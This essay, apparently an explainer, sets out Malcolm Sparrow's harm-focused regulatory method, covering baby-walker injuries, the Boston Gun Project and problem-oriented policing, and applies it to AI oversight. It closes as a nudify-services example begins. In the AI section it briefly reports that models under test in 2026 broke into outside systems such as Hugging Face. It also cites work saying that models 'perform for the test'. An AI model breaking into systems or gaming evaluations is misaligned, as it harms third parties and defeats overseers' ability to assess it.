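# Malcolm Sparrow's regulatory craft as a model for AI regulators

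## Regulation as the control of harms

The regulatory craft is a way of running a regulatory agency that Malcolm Sparrow, a professor at the Harvard Kennedy School, has been developing and teaching for about thirty years. Its core idea is that a regulator should find specific harms, study how each one comes about, and design an intervention that suppresses it. A harm is a bad outcome that the agency exists to reduce, such as injuries, fraud or pollution. Sparrow developed the approach with agencies in fields like environmental protection, tax, customs and workplace safety. His books are about what an agency's officials should do with their time once the law is in place, a question that any agency overseeing artificial intelligence will face.

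Sparrow trained as a mathematician. According to Harvard University's *Biography*, he joined the British police in 1977 and served ten years, rising to detective chief inspector in charge of the fraud squad in Kent. He moved to Harvard in 1988 and has taught regulators ever since. Harvard University's page *Malcolm K. Sparrow* lists February 2027 as the date of the 51st run of his one-week course for senior officials.

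Sparrow makes this argument in three books. *The Regulatory Craft* (2000), written for regulators, criticises the management reforms of the day, recounts what happened at agencies that had begun to work on chosen problems, and sums up the method as "pick important problems and fix them". He told a conference of Australian and New Zealand regulators in 2023 that he has regretted the slogan ever since, because it sounds like common sense and officials take offence at the hint that they don't already do it. *The Character of Harms* (2008) is for a wider audience. People from public health, human rights groups and corporate risk departments kept applying for his courses, and he turned them away until he accepted their point that they controlled harms too. He wrote *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design* (2020), the shortest of the three, after the pandemic cancelled 162 hours of his scheduled teaching.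 It sets out five choices that every agency has made about its own design, knowingly or not.

### The half of government that protects

Sparrow begins by dividing government work into two halves. One half provides services such as schools, health care, roads and welfare payments. The other protects people from harms such as crime, pollution, dangerous workplaces and unsafe products. He calls the distinction crude and concedes that real agencies fit it messily, so the equal split is best read as a rule of thumb. His argument rests on how different the protective agencies are. They mostly impose obligations rather than provide services. They can seize property, suspend licences and put firms out of business, and critics fault them more for how they use power than for how they spend money.

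Conflict is part of a regulator's job because regulators ask somebody to take a loss for the public good. Sparrow points out that if some outcome would make every party happy, the market could probably have produced it without a regulator.

For decades, though, the advice these agencies received came from private business and was about customer service and process improvement. Sparrow thinks both are poor guides for regulators. A passport office exists to serve the person at the counter, but the person at a regulator's counter usually works for the company under inspection, and the people the agency protects are somewhere else and may never have heard of it. When reformers set out to reinvent the American customs service, the staff ended up in a painful debate over whether smugglers counted as customers. A more serious danger is capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it is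 supposed to control. In an interview with the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), published as *How regulators can benefit from a focus on risk* (2019), Sparrow warned that an agency that thinks of industry as its customer is especially prone to capture.

Process improvement fails for another reason. An agency can halve the time it takes to issue a licence without reducing any harm that licensing doesn't address. In an essay on what he calls the sabotage of harms, Sparrow (2012) goes further and argues that refining existing routines can make an agency less able to respond to anything unfamiliar. He doesn't reject either import outright. *The Regulatory Craft* has a chapter on each, and both chapter titles mention "merits" as well as limits.

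### Is reducing a bad the same as promoting a good?

An obvious objection to building a discipline around harms is that any harm can be redescribed as a shortage of something good. Crime control becomes public safety, pollution control becomes environmental stewardship, and fighting corruption becomes promoting integrity. If both descriptions refer to the same problem, it shouldn't matter whether a regulator aims to reduce the harm or increase the good.

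Sparrow raises this objection himself and illustrates it with a dirty frying pan. Police officers asked to wash it would start with the blackest spots. Social workers would find a clean patch and work outwards. Either way the pan gets clean, so perhaps the difference is only verbal.

As part of his reply, Sparrow describes a course in Brisbane where 61 executives from 26 professions, including fisheries, taxation, mine safety and gambling, quickly found that they shared the same organisational puzzles. This is decent evidence that controlling harms is a subject in its own right, but weak evidence on the point at issue, because it can't show that the executives would have worked any differently if someone had described their jobs in terms of goods.

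The better argument is that a specific harm happens in a specific way and so has weak points. In the essay on sabotage, Sparrow compares the regulator to an epidemiologist who studies a pathogen to find the ingredient or step that the disease cannot do without. In one of his examples, from the 1990s, traffickers crossing from Mexico to the United States hid drugs inside the double-skinned walls of refrigerated trucks. An official trying to stop that method knows what to examine and roughly what success would look like, while one whose task is to promote the integrity of the border has no particular reason to look inside a truck's walls.

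So the objection seems right about goals but wrong about daily work. Framing a task as reducing a harm or as promoting a good may make no difference to a mission statement or an annual target, but it makes a good deal of difference to what people go and look at. Sparrow also accepts that building good things, such as an honest culture inside an organisation, is useful work, but he thinks it is a different job that complements the control of harms and can't replace it.

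### Functions, processes and problems

What would it mean to organise an agency around harms? Sparrow distinguishes three ways of dividing up its work. An agency can organise by function, with specialist units for, say, investigation, law and laboratory science. It can organise by process, meaning the high-volume routines that every regulator has to run: answering calls, handling complaints, reviewing licence applications, processing tax returns. Or it can organise by problem. (A later paper of his on policing, summarised in Harvard University's *Archive* of his work, adds crisis response as a fourth kind of work.)

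Sparrow uses "problem" in a narrow sense, to mean a pattern of incidents larger than a single event, such as a spill, and smaller than a whole class of harm, such as air pollution. ANZSOG's *Malcolm Sparrow tells NRCoP Conference how to be a problem-centric regulator* (2023) reports his favourite sort of example, in which a safety agency learns that hospitals are dangerous places to work and sends inspectors on thousands of visits. Sparrow doesn't count this as problem-solving, because the agency has used analysis to aim its usual programme at a new target. If the agency instead asks what is injuring hospital staff and finds that nurses keep straining their backs, it has a problem that a team could study, tackle inventively, and perhaps reduce sharply within a year or two.

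Jeroen van der Heijden, a scholar of regulatory practice in New Zealand, writes in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* that an agency thinking in programmes defines its solutions tightly and the problem loosely, while an agency thinking in problems does the reverse.

Most agencies have a settled place for functions and processes but none for problems, because problems don't fit the divisions on an organisation chart. Environmental regulators are the clearest example. They traditionally have separate permit programmes for air, water and hazardous waste, depending on where the pollution goes. This arrangement works for a factory chimney but not for radon in people's homes or an exotic fish that upsets a lake. In *Joining the Regulatory Fold* (2012), Sparrow recounts how these agencies tried reorganising around the most pressing problems of the day, which left no unit responsible for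 other problems, and then tried a dedicated unit for each type of problem, which became expensive as the types multiplied. More recently, many regulators have kept their permanent structure and formed temporary project teams around particular problems, disbanding each team when its problem is under control.

Sparrow told ANZSOG in 2019 that problem-solving adds to a regulator's routine work and does not replace it. He warned that a regulator who falls behind on the routine work will soon face public embarrassment.

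### Compliance or risk

Sparrow frames a regulator's purpose as a choice between two models. Under the legal model, the regulator's job is to secure compliance with existing law. Under the expert model, the job is to reduce harm and the law is one of several tools, so officials may also try to influence conduct that is harmful but legal.

The legal and expert models often lead to the same decision. They differ over two awkward cases that van der Heijden takes from the opening chapter of *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design*: conduct that is illegal but harmless, and conduct that is harmful but legal. An official who follows the legal model strictly will pursue the first and ignore the second, while one who follows the expert model will be tempted to do the reverse. In 2012, Sparrow thought that regulators were moving towards the expert model, which he attributed largely to public anger after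 the attacks of September 2001 and the global financial crisis.

The drawback of the expert model is that it relies on officials' discretion. A company that has obeyed every rule can reasonably ask what authority an official has to put pressure on it. When officials choose their targets, they may also treat two similarly placed firms quite differently. Sparrow admits that careful selection conflicts with the traditional regulatory values of consistency and fairness. In the 2019 interview, he defends discretion by arguing that removing it tends to produce "utter stupidity", because officials then have to apply standard procedures to non-standard situations. He would rather hold them to account for the quality of their judgement.

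That seems to answer the charge of arbitrariness well, but the question of authority only partly. An official with no legal power can still persuade, publish findings or bring companies together, but can't compel a firm that refuses. The expert model therefore needs legal backing for cases where persuasion fails.

### What is a risk-based regulator?

Sparrow insists that the conduct of regulators is a separate subject from regulations. Lawyers study the quality of the rules, and economists study whether the benefits exceed the costs. He complains that hardly anybody studies what officials do between the passing of a law and the protection people actually get. The phrase "regulatory reform" is therefore ambiguous. A government can cut red tape or scrap an old rule for each new one and call the result reform without addressing how inspectors do their work.

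"Risk-based regulation" has the same ambiguity. It could mean rules that become more demanding as risk rises, or an agency's practice of using risk to guide its own behaviour. The two can coexist. A participant in a Sparrow workshop, quoted in ANZSOG's *New insights for regulators with Harvard's Professor Malcolm Sparrow*, said that taking a risk-based approach while enforcing risk-based legislation adds a layer of complexity.

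Even "risk-based regulator", which can only refer to a person or an agency, turns out to have several meanings. Sparrow collects these:

- The agency concentrates its resources on the most serious risks. (Hardly anyone disagrees, and it settles very little about what to do on Monday.)
- It puts up with more leftover risk and stops bothering companies about trivial breaches. This is what many in industry hope the phrase means.
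- It carries out the same inspections as before but chooses where to go from a list of sites ranked by risk score.
- It changes the inspection itself, so that a visit concentrates on trouble spots identified in advance.
- It hands more of the work of identifying and controlling risks to the companies, and relies less on detailed rules.

Some of these meanings conflict. An agency that ranks sites by risk may inspect a large company every month, while an agency that delegates may let the same company run its own safety system and check the paperwork occasionally. Both can truthfully call themselves risk-based. Sparrow prefers a different meaning, organising around specific problems and reducing them, and a regulator could do everything on the list without attempting that.

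### Two senses of "process"

By process-based work, Sparrow means routines inside the agency. Many AI rules instead place procedural duties on companies, which must assess risks, test their models, keep documentation or submit to audits. This approach is called process-focused oversight here. Sparrow's doubts about agencies that organize their work around routines are not, by themselves, an argument against laws of this type.

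A law might oblige frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, to assess risks and report serious incidents. The agency could log each report, check that it arrived on time and file it, which would be process-based work. But an analyst could also compare the reports, notice that one kind of failure keeps occurring at several companies, and ask for a team to work on it. The law is the same in both cases, but the regulator is solving problems only in the second. Conversely, a legislature could order an agency to reduce a specific harm, and the agency could respond by counting its inspections.

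### Where the approach comes from, and a neighbour

The closest precursor of Sparrow's method is problem-oriented policing, which the American scholar Herman Goldstein set out in an article in 1979 and a book in 1990. Goldstein complained that police looked for crime only as clusters on a map and responded only by sending patrols to those clusters. He urged them to look for other patterns, such as repeat victims, a feud between gangs, or one offender working across a city, and to design a response to each. Sparrow credits Goldstein with giving police a substantial head start over other regulators, and says that what police call "problem-oriented" is what other agencies call "risk-based". He is disappointed that so much policing still consists of sending officers to dots on a map.

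Sparrow's approach is easy to confuse with responsive regulation, the theory that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in their 1992 book of that name. Ayres and Braithwaite deal with how hard to enforce. In their pyramid of sanctions, the regulator begins at the bottom with persuasion, moves up to warnings and penalties if a company resists, and comes back down when it cooperates. The pyramid is useful to an official who already knows which company to deal with and what it is doing wrong. Sparrow asks which harm to attack in the first place, so an official could use his method to choose the harm and the pyramid to deal with a company that resists. The difference matters when every company is cooperating and people are still getting hurt, because the pyramid then gives the regulator no reason to escalate and someone has to find out how the harm is happening.

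## How a problem-solving project works, and the evidence for it

Sparrow divides a problem-solving project into six stages. Somebody nominates a problem. A team then defines it precisely, decides how to measure success, designs an intervention, carries it out with regular reviews, and closes the project. Police already had a four-stage version called SARA (scanning, analysis, response, assessment), which John Eck and William Spelman published in 1987. Sparrow (2018) explains in *Problem-oriented policing* that experience with other regulators led him to separate nomination from the other stages and to insist on a formal ending. He also has the team choose its measure of success before it thinks about solutions, whereas assessment comes last in SARA.

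One of his examples, from *The Character of Harms*, illustrates every stage. In the early 1990s, more than 20,000 American infants a year went to hospital emergency departments with injuries from baby-walkers, the wheeled seats that let a child who can't yet walk move around the house. Many had fallen down stairs. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for household products, took on the problem. Its work began years before Sparrow published his stages, so the case isn't a test of them.

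### Nominating a problem

Nominations can come from staff, complaints, accident data or another country's experience. Sparrow wants them all to go to one central point, where managers compare them against agreed criteria and decide which to pursue.

Sparrow wrote in Canadian Government Executive (2002) that when executives skip this and ask each line manager to name the risks in their own area, the managers name risks that they already know about, that fit inside their programme, and that they don't mind disclosing. Those are usually the risks the agency controls best. Another mistake is to assume that whoever nominates a problem will lead the project. The keenest staff soon notice that every suggestion brings them more work, and they stop making them. Some agencies also feel obliged to start a project for every problem on the list. Sparrow told the ANZSOG conference that managers have to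 learn early how to say no without discouraging people.

The walker problem arrived with a solution already attached. Advocacy groups petitioned the CPSC in 1992 to ban walkers. According to CPSC, the commission denied the petition in 1993 and began work on a mandatory rule about stair falls in 1994. It had turned down the remedy and kept the problem. (Canada did ban walkers, in 2004.)

When an agency picks a problem, others have to wait, and critics worry about who decides. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, argue that the choice is inescapably political. Which problems officials see as important depends on the theories they hold, the resources they have, and what they need to do to keep the confidence of politicians and the public. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators could, according to the prevailing economics, concentrate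 on the stability of individual banks, and they didn't recognise the danger in the connections between banks.

Sparrow replies that agencies have always been selective but haven't admitted it. In the introduction to *The Regulatory Craft*, which Brookings (2016) offers as a sample, he calls uniform enforcement a myth that has saved regulators from explaining themselves. He lists officials' real reasons for letting offences go, from a lack of time to the offender's political connections. With a portfolio of named projects, everyone can at least see which problems the agency has taken up and which it hasn't, and the rest still get routine attention. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the alternative is even coverage, but a weaker one to the banking example, because an agency can't list a problem it hasn't thought of.

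### Defining it at the right size

At this stage the team's job is to study the problem without yet trying to fix it. In *The Character of Harms*, Sparrow illustrates this with a knotted string. An adult will turn it around, hold it up to the light and work out which strand to loosen first, while a child will tug at it and make the knot worse.

The knot image also helps to explain why Sparrow places a problem between the single incident and the whole class of harm. "Air pollution" is many separate knots, and loosening one does nothing for the others, so an agency that works at that level tends to fall back on a general programme. A single accident is too small, because an agency can handle every case perfectly and still get just as many the following year. Between the two are groups of incidents that happen in roughly the same way, and one well-chosen change can prevent many of them.

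The category "walker deaths" covers several different problems. CPSC had reports of 34 children who died in incidents involving walkers after 1973. Ten had fallen down stairs, nine had drowned (in pools, a toilet and a bucket), six had tipped over or fallen out, six had suffocated, and three had died in other ways. Stair falls all happen the same way, with the wheels going over an edge and the seat following, and a designer can address that. But a walker that stops at the top of a staircase would not prevent the drownings.

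Teams often make the mistake of writing a favourite tool into the definition of the problem. One task in a set of slides by Sparrow (2012), "expanding drug awareness resistance programs in the schools", does this. Another task on the slides, dealing with burglaries by high-school students on their way home in mid-afternoon, does not specify a tool. Even a careful definition is a matter of judgement, and Sparrow calls the choice of dimensions "an inherently messy business". The people who petitioned for a ban saw a product that nobody should sell, while the CPSC looked at the same injuries and saw a bad design, and each definition largely determined the remedy.

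### Choosing the measure before the remedy

Sparrow told the ANZSOG conference that this is a discipline "almost no one will naturally want to follow". Teams want to get on with the solution. But once they have a plan, they tend to measure whether they carried it out, which doesn't show whether the harm fell. If they choose the measure and record a starting level before they plan, they can try one remedy after another and judge each by the same measure. Sparrow found that in successful projects, devising the measure took as much imagination as devising the plan.

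The important measure was the number of injured infants, which a national sample of emergency departments already supplied. If the CPSC had started from a new design standard, it might have counted the models on sale that met the standard instead. Sparrow describes the problem as falls down stairs, but the figures he quotes cover all emergency-department injuries involving walkers, which dropped from roughly 25,000 a year in the early 1990s to 2,600 in 2005. This difference matters for working out what caused the drop.

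### Designing and carrying out the intervention

With the measure in place, the team can look for a remedy, and Sparrow wants it to search without favoring the agency's usual tools. The executives he worked with reported that their successful remedies were new, and that teams had to be free to experiment and quickly drop what failed. They couldn't have said in advance what would work or what it would cost, which is awkward for an agency whose budget depends on promising specific results.

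The CPSC worked with manufacturers on a revised voluntary standard. The new designs limited the directions a walker could move in and made it harder to tip if a wheel went over the edge of a stair. Meanwhile the proceeding for a mandatory rule stayed open, which probably helped to make the industry take the problem seriously.

A project in Florida used quite different tools. Lakeside property owners had been filling in the shoreline and removing plants to make sandy beaches, which endangered the water in two chains of lakes. Between October 1999 and September 2000, the state's Department of Environmental Protection dealt with all 94 violations that were apparent at the outset. A targeted information campaign led to voluntary restoration in 90 of them, and the department took enforcement action over the other four. The CPSC could change what a limited number of manufacturers made, so parents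 didn't have to do anything differently. Florida had no manufacturers to work through, so it had to persuade the owners.

An owner who restored the shore voluntarily got off more lightly than one who faced enforcement, so critics worry about equal treatment. Few people would object if everyone had the same offer, but an agency whose officials are told to invent remedies can't guarantee similar terms to the next group of offenders. Sparrow answers that discretion exists anyway, much of it in the hands of inspectors who work alone or in pairs, out of their supervisors' sight. A formal project has agreed selection criteria, a file and periodic reviews, so somebody can check the decisions afterwards. This seems right as a comparison with ordinary fieldwork, but it offers less to a company that wants to know in advance how an agency will treat it.

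The other worry is capture, since the CPSC was negotiating safety rules with the firms that would have to follow them. Florida staff reported that many colleagues dismissed problem-solving as a "soft option" from managers who were selling out to political pressure. One of Sparrow's safeguards is a list of things managers must not consider when they select problems, which is meant to keep out political interference and corrupt influence from industry. The list does not cover bargaining over the remedy, where an independent measure is probably the better protection. The injury counts came from hospitals, so the manufacturers could not have passed off a useless standard as a success for long.

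Many projects stall at this point. In 1998 the Florida staff listed ten reasons why problem-solving was "impossible". Everyone was already busy with tasks that had deadlines, the project work had no budget or legal mandate, and teams weren't sure whether they were allowed to commit the agency's resources. They also lacked analysts. Sparrow estimates that analysis takes about 20% of a project's effort, which is usually more analysis than an agency has available. He says Florida overcame these obstacles through sustained support from managers, some visible successes, and a formal system for running projects.

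The walker standard had gaps too. *Baby walker injury, disability, and death in a high-income middle eastern country* reports that some manufacturers lacked certification from the American trade association, and that the brakes could fail to stop a fast-moving walker. The standard also did not address children using a walker to reach something dangerous.

### Closing the project

Sparrow gives three reasons to close a project: it has succeeded well enough that the problem is no longer a priority, it has failed and the staff would do more good elsewhere, or a crisis needs everyone's attention for a while. Closing is hard because the public sector normally rewards good work with more money and more people for the same thing, whereas a team that has cut a harm by 90% has to accept being disbanded. But an agency that opens projects faster than it closes them ends up with unfinished work and no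 results to show.

Harms can return after a project closes, and Sparrow has seen teams that had no data to explain why. He therefore wants monitoring, with some kind of alarm, in place before the team breaks up.

The case of infant walkers shows how hard it is to say when a harm is low enough. By Sparrow's figures, injuries had fallen 90% by 2005, which would have been a natural place to stop. But they still averaged 2,801 a year from 2006 to 2009. A mandatory federal standard came into force in 2010, and MDedge reports that the average for the following years was 2,165, or 23% lower. *Injuries Associated with Infant Walkers Still Sending Children to the Emergency Department* (Nationwide Children's Hospital, 2018) lists falls down stairs among the three leading causes of injury and supports a ban, which the CPSC had rejected 25 years earlier.

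### Why agencies go back to counting

Even after a good project, an agency can slip back into reporting outputs such as inspections and fines. Sparrow (2008), in *Puzzles of measurement*, attributes this largely to how agencies organise their work. An agency that organises its work into programmes naturally reports levels of activity, and its officials like the numbers to go up every year.

Outsiders encourage the habit. PEER (2025), an environmental advocacy group, criticises the same Florida department for a decline in enforcement, from an average of 1,303 cases a year in 1996–2010 to 431 in 2011–2018 and 638 in 2019–2024, while the state's population kept growing. No evidence links this decline to problem-solving, and PEER may well be right that the department has become too lenient. But the shoreline project would add only four cases to such a count, although it dealt with 94 violations.

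Sparrow describes this trap in the introduction to *The Regulatory Craft*. An agency's enforcement numbers suddenly drop, and its old allies protest. The agency replies that it has found better methods, but it can't supply proof when the allies ask for it. Sparrow's remedy is to include each project's results in the agency's regular performance reports. This works only if the project measured the right thing. Even the Florida figures count violations rather than harm to the water, so they don't show whether the lakes got any cleaner.

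### How much of the fall did the walker standard cause?

Later research confirms that walker injuries fell steeply. *Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues, 2018) used national emergency-department data on children younger than 15 months. According to The Hospitalist, it estimated 20,650 injuries in 1990, 3,201 in 2003 and 1,995 in 2014. Its starting figure is lower than Sparrow's, but his figure of 2,600 for 2005 falls between its estimates for 2003 and 2014.

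The cause is less clear. Sims and colleagues credit the improved voluntary standard, publicity about the danger after the 1992 petition, and the growing popularity of stationary activity centres, which keep a baby busy but have no wheels.

The timing of the fall in injuries gives some support to the view that the standard caused it. *The Reasons and Associated Injuries Related to Baby Walkers Use Among Children* cites CPSC figures of 20,100 injuries in 1995 and 8,800 in 1999. Injuries had barely changed three years after the petition, but they more than halved in the next four years. If publicity alone had caused the fall, some of it should have come earlier. The activity centres are harder to rule out as a cause.

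The types of injury are a better clue to the standard's effect. Healio (2018) reports that between 1990 and 2003 stair-fall injuries fell by 91% and all walker injuries by 84.5%. If families had merely stopped using walkers, every type of injury should have fallen by about the same proportion. If we roughly assume that three quarters of the injuries in 1990 were stair falls, the other injuries fell by about 65%. The standard was mainly about stairs, so most of that 65% probably came from fewer babies being in walkers. If stair falls had also fallen by 65%, they would have dropped to 35% of their 1990 level, but they dropped to 9%. On these assumptions, the standard prevented roughly three quarters of the stair falls that would otherwise have remained. That would be a very good result for a voluntary standard, but it is much less than the full 90% drop.

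### Boston and the police studies

The strongest evidence for problem-solving comes from policing, where Sparrow's approach has its roots. The best-known case is the Boston Gun Project, to which Sparrow devotes a chapter of *The Regulatory Craft*. In 1995 the Harvard researchers David Kennedy, Anthony Braga and Anne Piehl began working with the Boston police and other agencies on killings among young people. They traced at least 60% of the killings to about 60 gangs, whose members made up less than 1% of the city's youth. From 1996 officials met gang members and warned them that if anyone in a gang shot somebody, the whole gang would face every legal sanction available. Youth workers offered help at the same time. This approach depended on choosing a problem narrower than youth violence in general but broader than a single murder.

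Braga, Kennedy and colleagues reported in 2001 that the monthly number of homicide victims aged 24 and under had fallen by 63%. The intervention covered the whole city, so they had to compare Boston with other cities. Youth homicide was falling in much of the United States at the time, but they found that Boston's drop stood out from the trend in most other large cities. In 2005, Richard Rosenfeld and colleagues compared Boston with the 95 largest American cities and could not distinguish its drop statistically from the general decline. Boston had only a few youth homicides a month, so chance could produce large percentage changes. The project probably saved lives, but 63% isn't a reliable estimate of its effect.

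Many studies together provide better evidence than a single city can. Joshua Hinkle, David Weisburd and colleagues reviewed 34 evaluations of problem-oriented policing published between 1989 and 2018, 24 more than an earlier version of the review covered. Each compared a place or group that received the approach with one that received standard policing, and some assigned the treatment at random. The summary, *Does problem-oriented policing reduce crime and disorder* (2020), reports an overall 34% reduction in crime and disorder. Because the police responses differed from place to place, this average comes closer to testing the method than an evaluation of any single tactic could. It is also smaller than the 80% or 90% reductions in the celebrated cases.

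The review provides less evidence about where the method works. Twenty-eight of the studies come from the United States, five from the United Kingdom and one from Canada. The College of Policing's *Problem-oriented policing* (2017), a British guide to the research, rates the evidence for an overall effect on crime as very strong but the evidence on where the approach works as low.

Sparrow accepts that agencies should evaluate large permanent programmes in this way, but he thinks the techniques fit problem-solving badly. An evaluation may take three to five years, by which time the team should have moved on. The best teams also catch problems so early that there is no large reduction to measure. He argues that if you open a broken watch, replace the spring and see it run again, you don't need fifty other watches to know that you fixed it. This is persuasive when investigators can observe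 the mechanism directly, as aviation engineers often can. In Boston and with the baby-walkers, nobody had such a clear view and several things were changing at once, so a comparison group would have been most useful there.

### The record of other regulators

Outside policing, the evidence consists largely of success stories that Sparrow or the agencies chose. At the start of *The Character of Harms*, Sparrow lists nine harms that he describes as substantially reduced. In his accounts there, only the baby-walker example includes a count of people hurt before and after. Nigeria's campaign against pirated discs ended with the country's removal from an American watch list, and a Canadian project on fairground rides won its department's annual prize. For a Dutch project on trains that pass red signals, he gives the goal but not the result. These projects may all have worked, but a list of successes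 can't show how often the method fails. Formal closure would help, since an agency that kept a file on every failed project would know its success rate.

An agency can succeed with one project without adopting the method. Sparrow (2008), in *Structures, protocols, and interactions*, mentions the US Customs Service, which solved a problem with port-running, a smugglers' tactic at the Mexican border, but did not make its approach a general practice. He told ANZSOG that the capacity for problem-solving is often fragile and can fade when its champions leave or the politics change.

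## Applying the method to AI

Very few writers on AI regulation seem to have drawn on Sparrow. None of the nine books listed on Sparrow's *Publications* page is about AI. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, makes one of the fullest arguments for a frontier AI regulator and shares Sparrow's faith in officials' discretion, but doesn't mention him. Sparrow may have influenced AI policy indirectly, through the officials he has taught, though that would be hard to trace.

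A proposal for regulating AI can resemble Sparrow's method without drawing on it, because fitting the intervention to the harm is an old idea. NAIAC (2023), a committee that advised the White House on AI, calls it "a mainstay of regulatory analysis" and cites a book Stephen Breyer wrote before he joined the Supreme Court. The proposals below are therefore best read as parallel arguments rather than applications of Sparrow's method.

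### What the rules ask of companies now

Most current rules for frontier developers focus on process. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models to test and secure them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a regulator inside the European Commission. Under the Act's timetable, these duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine companies that break them. The reporting duty is vaguer than it sounds. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that its reach depends on how "serious incident" is defined.

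For AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, the Act has a longer list of duties, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Most of these were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. National enforcement has been slow too. ICTRecht's *One AI Act, Multiple Supervisory Authorities* describes a March 2026 warning from the Dutch data protection authority that effective enforcement was not always possible yet. The Dutch bill to implement the Act was still out for consultation.

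The nearest equivalent in the United States is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

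An official who reads a company's risk assessment can learn which dangers the company tested for, what it found, and whether it followed its own plan. Most of this work happens in private, so outsiders would know little about it if companies didn't have to write these assessments. But an assessment can't show whether anyone was hurt, or whether fewer people were hurt than last year. Test results also don't reliably predict how a model behaves in use. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that oversight relies on benchmarks that miss how models "perform for the test".

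A company's file also covers only that company's systems. A website that makes fake nude pictures with a small, freely available image model falls far below the threshold for the frontier duties, so its owner has nothing to file.

### The case for starting from harms

American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by the Institute for Law & AI's count. The bills covered issues as different as deepfakes, biased decision-making and rogue AI, yet the press called all of them "AI legislation". In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) sort such laws by the harm they address, the design of the intervention, and the actor they target. They conclude that interventions work better the more precisely policymakers can identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it.

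This is close to Sparrow's advice on defining a problem, but Curl and Rozenshtein are advising lawmakers. A law against deepfakes can specify the harm exactly and still leave officials with no idea where to begin.

A related argument is that "AI" is the wrong unit for a rule. Farrar (2026) reports in *Harvard Expert* that Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants governments to regulate AI like any other technology. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that rules target uses and their effects, and that lawmakers use technical proxies sparingly. A technical category can include harmless systems and miss harmful ones. It can also lead to a remedy that doesn't fit the harm. The AI Act, for instance, requires people to label deepfakes, which may help a voter who sees a fake speech but does nothing for a girl whose classmates already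 know that the picture of her is fake.

Whichever harm an agency chooses to reduce, it needs to know whether that harm is falling. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, propose a standardised, independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Independent verification matters here for the same reason it did with the baby-walker injury counts.

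Harm from AI is hard to measure, though. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) notes that an international monitor already lists thousands of AI harms, but warns that a basic measurement problem could undermine the new reporting rules. The missing denominator is the amount of AI use. If harmful incidents double while use triples, more people are hurt even though the rate of incidents per use falls by a third. An agency needs the total to decide whether the problem deserves its attention, and the rate to judge whether a remedy is working.

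prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, takes the harm-focused view furthest. The writer, a software engineer, fears that rules against speculative harms will entrench wrong assumptions and protect established companies, and would rather build the technical capacity to notice real harms early and respond quickly. This is sensible advice for any harm that society can afford to see happen a few times. It is much less reassuring if the first case could be a disaster.

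### The case for starting from the developer

AI models can cause harm before they are released. During the summer of 2026, models under test broke into the systems of outside organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A regulator that relied on user complaints would have received none, because the models had no users. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress that safeguards for public release could not have helped, because the companies had not released the models. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research.

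MacCarthy and Beier's reasoning is closer to Sparrow's than their conclusion suggests. They look at a group of incidents, notice that all of them arose in development and testing, and propose a procedure for those stages. Sparrow has no objection to a procedural remedy, provided that somebody keeps checking whether the incidents become rarer.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. The laws could apply to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research. This would spare small firms, and the rules would still apply when a company replaced its model or used a new one only internally. It would also put the duty on the people who decide how to train, safeguard and test the systems. However, it would miss a small company or anonymous website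 that did serious damage without spending much on research.

The broader theory behind such laws is management-based regulation, which requires a company to analyse its own risks, plan how to control them, and keep checking. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2025), Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI is so varied that it needs flexible rules, and prefers "leashes" to "guardrails". Unlike a fixed guardrail, a leash moves with the dog, but somebody has to hold it. Coglianese and Colton Crum develop the idea in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025).

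Management-based rules are most useful where a regulator cannot prescribe one solution for every company or easily measure the result. If officials could measure the result, they could set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it. Some evidence from outside AI suggests the approach can work. Lori Bennear (2007) compared American factories in states with and without laws that required them to plan how to prevent pollution, and found that factories under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by more. The factories reported their own releases, so this is decent evidence, but not proof, that compulsory planning can produce more than paperwork.

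Emergent harms are another reason to doubt that a regulator can begin with a list of harms. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) criticises current AI rules for assuming that officials can identify and enumerate harms and then reduce them one at a time. The criticism applies at least as strongly to a portfolio of Sparrow-style projects. A general duty on companies to keep looking for harms might uncover some that nobody had listed, but only if the companies are willing to find them.

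How well an AI regulator can test its own work depends largely on whether anyone outside the company can see the harm and count it. Where they can, that count is the best available test, and a regulator that only checks procedures gives it up. Where the danger arises inside a laboratory and hasn't yet hurt anyone, the regulator may have only the company's own records to rely on.

### Working through an example: nudify services

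Nudify services generate fake nudes from ordinary photographs of real people. The harm is specific and recurring, and at least two public authorities have acted against it, so it is a suitable case for trying Sparrow's method. The enforcement actions described here are real, but the project built around them is an illustration that no regulator has carried out as a whole.

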